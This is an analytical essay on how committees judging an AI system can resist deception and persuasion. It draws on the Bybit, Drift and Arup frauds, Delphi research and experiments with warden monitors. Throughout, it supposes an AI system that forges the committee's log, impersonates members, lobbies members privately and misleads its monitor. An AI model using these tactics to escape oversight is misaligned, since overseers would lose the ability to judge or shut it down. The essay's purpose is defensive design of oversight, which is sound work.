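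That comment fits Asch's finding that even a mistaken ally makes people more willing to say what they see. An appointed critic, human or AI, may therefore help members voice doubts they already have, but do little to create doubts in members who have none. For the committee judging the AI system, an engineer who really thinks the system is unsafe is more useful than a colleague told to say so, particularly if she has a vote. If nobody on the committee has such doubts, the company could look for an outsider who does and give that person access to the raw records. A persuader can prepare members for the objections an appointed critic is likely to raise, but it will find it harder to prepare them for something it didn't know anyone had found.

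## What happened when one deceiver faced several approvers

Most of the experiments on discussion used students or paid volunteers, who lost little or nothing by being fooled. Thieves have also tried to fool people who approve transfers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In two recent cases the money was cryptocurrency. Anyone can inspect cryptocurrency transfers on a public ledger called a blockchain, so investigators could reconstruct much of what happened.

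### Three executives and one false screen

On February 21, 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in a theft that the FBI attributed to North Korea. According to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer, the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives all had to sign off on what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts. Zhou approved it from his home in Singapore. Half an hour later, his finance chief phoned to tell him that all the ether, a major cryptocurrency, was gone.

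Bybit collected its signatures through a web page run by a company called Safe. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that the wallet that held Bybit's ether carried out any instruction with three valid signatures. The hackers had altered the page so that it described the ordinary transfer, but the executives' three genuine signatures approved an instruction that gave the hackers control of the wallet.

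All three approvers relied on the same page. The security firm Sygnia, which investigated for Bybit, found the same altered code on every machine used to propose or sign the transfer, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). The code ran only when the request came from Bybit's wallet or one other address, which probably belonged to the hackers, so Safe's other customers would have seen nothing unusual. Two minutes after the theft, the hackers restored a clean version.

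No objection appears in these accounts, and it is hard to see what would have prompted one. If the three executives had phoned each other to compare screens, they would all have described the same harmless transfer. Rivas and colleagues infer that the page restored the original description after each signature, before the request went to the next person. The second and third approvers therefore saw a routine request that a colleague had already signed, so their checks were primed, like those of many hospital nurses.

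The approvers did have one source of information separate from the web page, the hardware devices they signed with, which hold the signing key and can have their own screens. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis says that Bybit's approvers signed without verifying the full details on those devices. Rivas and colleagues agree that the approvers trusted the web page, but think the check would have been hard. Much of what a device could have displayed was long strings of characters, and the most telling difference from an ordinary transfer was a single digit, a 1 where there is normally a 0. An approver who spotted the digit might still have let it pass, because Bybit had legitimately approved a similar-looking instruction on January 14.

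What the executives' devices displayed remains unconfirmed. Days after the theft, Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the rival exchange Binance, asked whether the approvers had signed blind or had checked badly, and later accounts don't fully settle the question. The answer affects what a company should fix, because training helps approvers who didn't look but does little for those who looked and couldn't read what they saw.

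If each of the three approvers had an independent 10% chance of noticing something wrong on the device, there would have been a 27% chance that at least one of them noticed. A simple automatic check that compared the signatures with the transfer shown on the page would have found the mismatch, because the signatures matched the hidden instruction instead. Safe appears to have added such a check since. If the hackers had known about it, they might have worked around it, but they would have had to show at least some of the approvers something closer to the truth.

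Bybit also had a different kind of reviewer, an AI system that looked for unusual patterns in withdrawals. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point told Communications of the ACM that such systems struggle with deception that takes place before a transaction reaches the blockchain. The errors of Bybit's system may well have been independent of the executives' errors, but it monitored a later stage than the one where the deception took place.

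According to *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS, Bybit knew before the theft that Safe's software didn't work with another of its security services, but kept using the software. It is unclear whether the other service would have caught the false instruction.

Bybit announced that the hackers had totally deceived its signers and that its own systems were intact. Bybit had an obvious interest in saying so, although Safe accepted that the trouble began on Safe's side. According to an analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (2025), requiring several signatures guarantees nothing if an attacker can compromise the signers. That is true when all the signers rely on the same screen, but requiring several signatures still protected Bybit against a dishonest executive or a single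 stolen key.

### Two council members out of five

On April 1, 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. Drift's five-member Security Council could change how the platform worked, and any two members could authorize an action.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) describes a long preparation that began in the fall of 2025, when people posing as a trading firm started getting to know Drift's staff. They attended industry conferences, joined working sessions, helped fix small problems and deposited more than $1 million of their own. Later, two council members unwittingly signed approvals that handed over administrative control of the platform.

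The two members signed in advance. An ordinary request on Solana expires after about 90 seconds, but the blockchain also allows a kind that stays valid until someone submits it. Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack* gives the company's own timeline:

- On March 23, four accounts for such long-lived requests appeared, two linked to council members and two to the attackers.
- On March 27, Drift replaced a council member and moved to a new council arrangement.
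- By March 30, the attackers had effective access to two of the five signers under the new arrangement.
- On April 1, they used the approvals, took control within minutes and removed the limits on withdrawals.

Drift carried out approved actions instantly. *Inside the Drift Exploit*, a blog post by Range, which sells security tools, says the March 27 change removed an earlier delay between approval and action. If so, Drift lost its waiting period five days before the exploit, when it would have helped most.

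How the thieves got the two approvals is still uncertain. Drift said its staff had likely been manipulated but gave no details. The security firm BlockSec concluded that the attackers used phishing or misleading requests, and Range also thinks they probably misrepresented what the members were approving. A day after the theft, Garcia (2026) wrote in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* that the thieves had duped the council, but that this was not quite the usual case of winning people's trust. Later accounts put much more weight on the months of friendship.

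Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* instead attributes the approvals to compromised devices. Both explanations could be partly true. But if the attackers got the approvals mainly through the devices, the case is less about persuasion and more like the Binance theft of October 2026, in which the thieves used a valid signature from the exchange's own wallet, according to The Straits Times' *Hackers paid US$15 to drain US$2.5b from Binance in one hit*.

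Crowell & Moring also does not specify whether the two members had met the false traders themselves, so it is unclear what the two had in common. These reports mention no objection from the other three members, who may never have received a request. A plain-language description of each approval's effect, from a source other than the requester, would probably have exposed the lie. Crowell & Moring recommends that approvers have complete and independently verified information before they act. Someone could also have noticed the accounts that appeared on March 23, which were on a public blockchain for nine days.

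### Where a higher quorum would have helped

The hackers who robbed Bybit fooled all the approvers with one screen. The thieves who robbed Drift, if most accounts are right, deceived individuals and needed only two of them. The table shows how much the quorum matters in each situation, assuming a company has five approvers and the deceiver has a 30% chance of fooling each one. In the second column the approvers respond independently, and in the third a shared display fools either all of them or none.

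| Consents needed out of five | Separate approaches | One shared display |
|---|---|---|
| One | 83.2% | 30% |
| Two | 47.2% | 30% |
| Three | 16.3% | 30% |
| Four | 3.1% | 30% |
| Five | 0.2% | 30% |

Drift required approval from two of its five council members. If the thieves approached each member separately and had a 30% chance of persuading each one, this rule was worse than relying on a single approver. A two-member council that required both to agree would give in only 9% of the time, so the three extra members, who probably made the council look safer, mostly gave the thieves more people to try. The two-of-five rule is safer than a single approver only if the deceiver's chance with each person is below about 13%.

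Organizations choose low quorums because members travel, fall ill and lose their keys. Crowell & Moring suggests requiring a majority, such as three of five or four of seven. If each person had a 30% chance of being deceived, the deceiver would succeed 16.3% of the time under the three-of-five rule and 12.6% under the four-of-seven rule.

Raising the quorum makes no difference when all the approvers rely on the same falsified display. If Bybit had required ten signatures, the hackers would have got all ten unless somebody had read a device screen closely.

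A deceiver who goes from person to person also risks meeting someone who raises the alarm. If each approach has a 30% chance of success and a 20% chance of ending in a report that stops the whole attempt, a deceiver who tries each of five members once has a 29% chance of getting two consents, compared with 47% without the risk of a report. Months of friendship reduce that protection, because a request from a familiar business partner seems less worth reporting. At Bybit, nobody had anything to report because the hackers never had to speak to an approver.

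An AI system that can alter the log shared by the committee judging it resembles Bybit's hackers, and one that talks to each member alone resembles Drift's thieves. Requiring three votes instead of two would help against the private conversations. To guard against an altered log, at least one member needs records that the system cannot change.

### Colleagues who were not there

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK and asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud, but a video call with what appeared to be the finance chief and several familiar colleagues removed those doubts. Over the following days, the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about US$25 million. Hong Kong police later said the fraudsters had faked everyone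 else on the call using recordings of the real people.

The police account concerns one employee, and it isn't public whether Arup's rules called for a second approver. In effect, one person's approval was enough, but to the employee the call seemed more like a committee that had already agreed. The number of people on the call was not evidence that the request was genuine, because a single party controlled everyone but the employee.

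Asch's students resisted a majority better when they had a single ally. The Arup employee could not have found one on that call, since the fraudsters decided what everyone else said. According to police, the figures on the call mostly gave orders and hardly interacted with the employee. Asking a question that only a real colleague could answer might have exposed them, and so might calling the finance chief on a number from the company directory. The fraud came to light when the employee checked with head office.

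An AI system under review might do the same thing more easily by sending the engineer a message that appears to come from the lawyer. It would not need video, since the people in Yan and colleagues' text chats could not tell AI teammates from human ones. Members of a committee that meets only online should therefore confirm each other's votes through a channel the system can't write to.

### People who refused

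The most famous refusal happened on a Soviet submarine, B-59, on October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American destroyers had found it near Cuba and were dropping small explosive charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had been out of touch with Moscow, its air was foul and its crew was exhausted.

Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky then talked with the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and with Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who happened to be sailing on B-59. Savitsky calmed down, and the submarine surfaced.

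In popular versions of the story, all three officers had to consent to a launch, and the captain and the political officer agreed but Arkhipov refused. The evidence for both the rule and the vote is thin. Orlov's account appeared about forty years after the event, and the captain of another submarine on the same mission doubted that Savitsky gave the order it describes. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov himself placed the danger later, after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired close by. Veterans also remember the launch rule differently, and some say that only Moscow could authorize the use of the weapon.

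Nobody was trying to deceive the crew either. The Americans meant the charges as a signal and had sent Moscow a description of their procedure, but it probably never reached the submarine. The officers shared a false impression because they all heard the explosions without having that description. If Orlov was right, one man with no better information than the captain still judged the situation differently, which supports the view that an extra approver helps even when everyone has the same evidence.

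But Arkhipov was an unusual extra approver. He had survived a reactor accident on another submarine the year before, and his position in the brigade gave his opinion weight with the captain. B-59 may therefore be a better argument for including one experienced person whom the others can't easily overrule than for including just any third person. Surfacing also let the crew test their belief without acting on it, since they could then see that no war was going on around them.

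More recently, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, the maintainer of an open-source project (the person who decides which outside changes it accepts) rejected an AI agent's request.

### The attempts nobody hears about

Bybit, Drift and Arup all became public because the deceivers succeeded. A finance clerk who deletes a strange message, or a council member who declines to sign, rarely makes the news. One exception, which Garcia mentions in Fortune, was an attempt against Ben Weiss, a reporter there.

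A failure rate can't be calculated from successful thefts alone. If thieves succeeded at two companies, quorums would have failed half the time if they had tried four companies, but only 0.5% of the time if they had tried four hundred. The published cases would look the same. In the Drift case, nobody outside the investigation knows whether the thieves asked two members and convinced both, or asked all five and three refused. The first would suggest a very persuasive deceiver, and the second a fairly ordinary one who benefited from a low quorum.

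The companies in these cases probably had weaker rules than most companies with as much to lose, because thieves look for large sums behind few approvals. Investigators also know how each case ended, so the digit that was 1 instead of 0 stands out more to them than it would have to an executive approving another routine transfer.

B-59 has the opposite problem, because people retell the story for its good outcome and tend to credit the person who said no. There may have been many other crises in which a second officer agreed with the first and nothing happened for unrelated reasons.

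The deceivers in these cases also lied mainly about facts. Zhou thought he was approving a transfer to another of his own company's accounts, and he would have refused if he had known that the instruction would give North Korea $1.5 billion. The Drift members, on most accounts, also didn't know what they were signing. The Arup employee came closer to being persuaded, because the video call overcame a doubt, but that doubt was also about a fact, whether the request came from the finance chief.

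A committee that judges an AI system may know all the relevant facts and still have to decide whether an odd incident was a harmless fault or a warning sign. If the system talks the members into the wrong answer, a second screen or a phone call to head office won't reveal the mistake. The thefts are good evidence about forged logs and false identities, but the experiments with debaters and quiz takers, though limited, are better evidence about whether a persuader could argue several careful people into a wrong judgment.

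## Whether members' judgments can be kept independent

The hackers who robbed Bybit had to falsify only one screen because all three approvers were looking at it. A company can decide what its approvers read, when they confer and how long they wait before an approval takes effect, though it can't make a persuader less persuasive. People who favor larger committees hope these controls will keep members from making the same mistakes. Critics expect a persuader that can talk to every member to find a way around the controls.

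### Evidence the persuader does not supply

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman compares a committee's information to witness testimony in Conversable Economist's *Interview with Daniel Kahneman Noise and Decision Making* (2022). He says the witnesses should not talk to each other and should preferably have seen the event from different perspectives. For the committee judging the AI system, that means giving at least one member records that the system did not write and cannot change.

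Suppose three members must all consent. The system has altered their shared log and can convince anyone who relies on it, but it has only a 30% chance of convincing a member who works from separate records. It succeeds every time if all three use the log, 30% of the time if one uses separate records, and 9% of the time if two do and their errors are independent.

The security firm Trail of Bits recommends something similar in *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*. Signers would check each transaction a second time on a separate, secure computer and compare the result byte by byte with the one on their signing device.

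People also have to use the separate source. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot scripted to steer them at ten points. At one point it favored a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price than a nearby alternative, and participants could look up both hotels on Google. People without any help followed the chatbot in 71.7% of all the steered choices, though many of those choices had no such listing to check. A company could ask the member with separate records to write down what they show before she opens the system's report.

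The system might still reach her source indirectly. Customer service files may repeat explanations that the system gave to customers, and an outside expert may have learned about the matter from documents the system wrote. The system could also point her to true but unrepresentative records. After a year of using the system throughout its business, a company might find few sources that the system hadn't influenced.

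### Written judgments before any discussion

*Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and the Harvard professor Cass Sunstein, is about the scatter in people's judgments, as distinct from bias, which is error in a consistent direction. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony imagines three people forecasting inflation. If they write their forecasts separately, the answers will differ widely, but if their boss speaks first, the others will drift toward her figure. He recommends collecting independent judgments before combining them. An interview about the book in Inquirer's *Why group discussions often make decisions worse* applies this to hiring, with interviewers filling in evaluation forms before they meet.

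Written votes protect a member who has seen through the system's argument from pressure by colleagues who haven't. In the earlier estimate based on Asch's experiments, pressure on a lone holdout raised the system's chance of unanimous consent from 2.7% to 5.3%. If the written votes are final, the chance stays at 2.7%.

Averaging separate judgments cancels random errors, but not a bias that a persuader has given every member. If the system has already convinced all three members, they will each write down the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Collecting members' first judgments before they hear the system's case would help more, but they would then need information from another source.

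Kahneman, Sibony and Dan Lovallo suggest a further step in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. The committee splits a large decision into separate questions, which members score first individually and then as a group. Nobody comments on the decision as a whole until everyone can see all the scores. One aim is to keep a compelling story from swaying the committee. The AI committee might score the seriousness of past incidents, the quality of the safety tests and the difficulty of a later shutdown. The system would then need convincing false answers to several questions, though it could still slant each answer if it wrote the material. A venture capital firm that adopted the method reported better decisions, but measuring the effect will take years.

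#### The Delphi method

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND designed in the 1950s, keeps a group's members apart throughout. A coordinator collects anonymous answers by questionnaire, sends everyone a summary and lets them revise their answers, usually for two or three rounds. The group's judgment is the average of the final answers.

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, tested the method, which replaces face-to-face discussion with anonymous feedback, on 14 groups of university students who answered about 350 factual questions. Discussion made estimates less accurate more often than not, while anonymous feedback usually made them more accurate. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, reviewed the later research. Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons and worse in one. They did better than simple averages of estimates from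 people who never interacted in 12 comparisons and worse in two.

Seeing other people's answers may not be what improves estimates, since in some studies people who only reconsidered their own did as well as those who received feedback, or better. Rowe and Wright think the feedback gave too little information, because it was usually just averages. In their own experiment, people who saw others' reasons changed their answers less readily than people who saw averages, but tended to move toward the truth when they did. A committee should therefore circulate reasons rather than vote counts.

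Nobody in these studies was trying to deceive the group, but two theses tested false feedback. In *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, Tolon (2005) asked people with mathematical training to estimate the areas of irregular shapes, then gave them a made-up group answer, and most moved toward it. In *The statistical manipulation of Delphi statements*, false averages were highly successful at steering panels of officers to a chosen value, and extra rounds made them more so.

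A persuader that writes the summaries could therefore control a Delphi panel without speaking to anyone on it. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reported that opinions usually converge from one round to the next, so even honest summaries reduce independence. The company should have a person prepare the summaries and keep the first-round answers, which better show how many members reached a conclusion separately.

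### Approvers who do not know each other

Delphi panelists don't know who else is on the panel. According to *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, this keeps them from deferring to people they see as superior or more expert. If the AI committee were anonymous in the same way, the manager couldn't simply follow the engineer, and a member whom the system had convinced would find it harder to lobby the others. The Delphi experiments don't show how much anonymity contributes, because they combine it with repeated rounds and controlled feedback.

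Anonymity also makes impersonation easier. Members who don't know each other can't phone to confirm a message, and people in text chats have trouble telling AI teammates from human ones. A system with access to the committee's channel might pose as two of its three members. To prevent this, someone every member trusts would have to relay messages, and the persuader could then focus on that person.

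It may be more useful to hide the approvers from the persuader. Suppose a company has 12 qualified people and draws three of them at random after the system has made its case. The system has had time to talk at length with six of the 12, and has a 60% chance of convincing each of them. The other six have read only its report, which has a 20% chance of convincing each of them. The chance that all three people drawn are convinced is 6%, compared with 21.6% if the system had known which three to talk to. The company would have to prepare 12 people instead of three and keep the system from influencing the draw.

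### Time between approval and effect

Trail of Bits also recommends time-locks, which hold a transfer for a set period so people can respond before the money moves. Drift apparently had such a delay and lost it days before the theft. During the wait, somebody may discover that the persuader lied, but a longer wait helps only if someone is looking. An outside reviewer with an independent 5% chance of finding the lie each day has a 51% chance of finding it within two weeks and a 79% chance within 30 days.

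Waiting may also weaken the persuasion, since in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments more than half of the shift in opinion had faded after a month. A committee benefits only if its members vote again after the wait. Otherwise the approval they gave when they were most persuaded takes effect. This is fairly speculative, because it extends experiments on individuals' political opinions to committees.

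A persuader can also use the waiting period to keep talking to the members, or to report an emergency and ask them to make an exception. The company could cut off contact during the wait and decide in advance who may shorten it.

A waiting period protects the company if the system stays off until the approval to run it becomes final, though keeping it off may do too much harm if it controls medical equipment. If the wait instead delays a shutdown by two weeks, the system has two more weeks to change the members' minds.

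### A monitor that warns the person

An AI monitor could follow each member's conversation with the system and warn that member about manipulation. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *LLM Wardens* with 120 people recruited online. Each person discussed four decisions with an AI system: which candidate to hire, which files a coding assistant could access, which business plan to present to a board and which fund to invest in. The system was honest in two of the conversations and had a hidden goal in the other two, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate.

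Some participants also had a "warden", an older and weaker AI model that read the conversation and sent them private notes. The warden could not block or reply to the other system's messages. The researchers also ran 14 scenarios with language models in place of people. In one, an isolated AI system asked its safety operator for unrestricted internet access.

| Who made the decision | Manipulator's success without a warden | Manipulator's success with a warden | Fall in honest system's success |
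|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.4% | 30.4% | 8.6 points |
| Language models | 34.7% | 12.3% | 14.8 points |

With human participants, the warden lowered the manipulator's success by 45 points in the investment decision, 39 in file access, 38 in the board pitch and 19 in hiring. Only the hiring result could easily be due to chance. Of the four tasks, hiring is probably the most like judging an AI system, because participants had to weigh mixed evidence. When the AI system was honest, the warden too often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering.

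The simulations suggest that a monitor needn't be as capable as the manipulator. The manipulator succeeded 13.5% of the time against a monitor no more capable than the model it protected, and 10.8% of the time against one as capable as the manipulator. The manipulator's success rate was also 23 points lower when the monitor could explain its concern than when it could send only a fixed warning.

#### One monitor for three people

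Participants in these experiments decided alone. If three approvers each had an independent 65.4% chance of giving way, all three would give way 28% of the time. If a warden lowered each chance to 30.4% and the errors stayed independent, all three would give way 2.8% of the time.

The three members' errors would probably not stay independent if they shared one warden. Suppose it warns all three in 63% of cases and none in the rest. A member gives way 10% of the time after a warning and 65.4% of the time without one, which again averages 30.4%. All three then give way 10.4% of the time, because they are all unprotected in the cases the warden misses. The warden cuts the risk of all three giving way from 28% to 10.4%, but raises ρ from zero to about 0.34. Giving each member a different model as warden would help, though models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

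#### What the warnings look like

The form of the warning seems to matter. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested four designs against no warning. Briefing people about manipulative tactics beforehand didn't significantly change how often they followed the chatbot, even when they also practiced writing a manipulative message. Warnings during the conversation lowered the rate from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to each warning, the rate was 63%, which was not significantly different from either figure.

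Each group had only about 30 people, so the other designs may have had effects too small to detect. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a training course will protect its approvers, because 80% of participants across all five groups never flagged a steered message.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect with 488 people who sought advice from an AI system with a harmful hidden goal. Some saw labels that named and explained the system's tactics during the conversation. Their beliefs shifted 78% less toward the system's goal than the beliefs of people who saw no labels. Smith and colleagues caution that earlier research found disclosure alone can backfire, for example by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust.

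These monitors mainly look for tactics such as flattery, guilt and false urgency. A persuader that calmly presents well-chosen false facts would give them less to detect, and facts and evidence persuaded people most in the 2025 experiments. The persuader also writes much of the text that the monitor reads, so it can try to mislead the monitor as well as the person. In Wachowiak and colleagues' study, the manipulator's general instructions didn't mention a warden. A system with information about its monitor could adapt to it, so 30.4% is probably optimistic for a committee that uses the same monitor for years.

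### Measuring ρ in a rehearsal

A company can test its arrangements before it depends on them. Sibony describes a "noise audit", in which an organization gives many people the same problem and measures how much their answers differ. At one investment firm, two analysts' valuations differed by 44% on average. To rehearse for persuasion, the organizers would present false cases and count how often several people accept the same one.

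Suppose 100 pairs of people face the same persuader. Each pair hears its own false case, and the two members don't talk to each other. Each person gives way 20% of the time, and both members do so in 12 pairs. If their errors were independent, both would give way in only 4 pairs (0.2 × 0.2 × 100). If they always erred together, both would give way in 20. The observed 12 is halfway between 4 and 20, so ρ = 0.5:

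ρ = (0.12 − 0.04)/(0.20 − 0.04) = 0.5

Each pair needs its own case. ρ depends on how much the persuader's success varies between cases, and that variation couldn't be measured in the rehearsal if all 200 people heard the same case.

A hundred pairs can show that the errors are not independent, but they give only a rough estimate of ρ. If the true ρ is 0.5, chance alone could easily produce an estimate anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. In the beta-binomial model, three approvers would all give way 5% of the time at ρ = 0.3 and 13% of the time at ρ = 0.7, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. Measuring ρ to within 0.1 would take about 450 pairs.

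Testing careful approvers takes an even larger rehearsal. If each gives way only 2% of the time, a ρ of 0.5 means that both give way in about one pair in a hundred. A rehearsal with 100 pairs would show no shared failures more than a third of the time, and the organizers might wrongly conclude that the errors were independent. Because results from pairs can't fully predict how three people fail together, a company with a committee of three should also rehearse with groups of three.

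Simulated people would be much cheaper. But Wachowiak and colleagues compared their human and simulated results and found that any single model predicted people badly and made overly uniform decisions. That could distort the correlation a company wants to measure.

#### From volunteers to approvers

Volunteers lose little by being wrong and can't consult company records, so they may give in to persuasion more often than approvers. But approvers share an employer, a set of documents and perhaps a year of working with the system, any of which could make their errors more alike.

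The persuader will change too, and a rehearsal measures how people respond to the arguments that today's system can find. A stronger system might find arguments that almost nobody resists, and the earlier ρ would not predict how often those occur. A company that uses the system under review as the persuader must also trust it to argue as well as it can. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one, and a company should repeat the test whenever it adopts a more capable system.

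### Whether a capable enough persuader defeats everything

The forum writer who compared extra approvers to half an inch on a five-inch fence would probably say the same of these arrangements, because a sufficiently capable persuader would find a story that fits the separate records, convinces people writing alone, survives the waiting period and gets past the monitor. Experiments with current systems can't refute this argument, and it seems right for a persuader of unlimited ability.

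Defenders can answer that each arrangement still reduces the number of arguments that work on everyone. Suppose that, without safeguards, 200 of the system's 1,000 possible arguments would convince all three members. If each of the five arrangements rules out 30% of the arguments left by the ones before it, about 34 remain. If the persuader is so capable that each arrangement rules out only 5%, about 155 remain.

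But the persuader needs only one argument that convinces everybody. If it can tell in advance which 34 will do so, the safeguards achieve nothing. If it has to pick at random, the safeguards cut its chance of success on the first attempt from 20% to 3.4%. With ten attempts and no penalty for failure, it succeeds about 89% of the time without the safeguards and 29% with them.

The answer therefore depends on how well the persuader can predict the members and how many attempts it gets. Current language models are poor substitutes for people, which makes it less useful for the persuader to rehearse privately against a simulated committee, but this may not last. A company can limit the attempts by giving the persuader one chance to state its case. It can also withhold the members' reasons, because each explained refusal helps the persuader rule out arguments that don't work.
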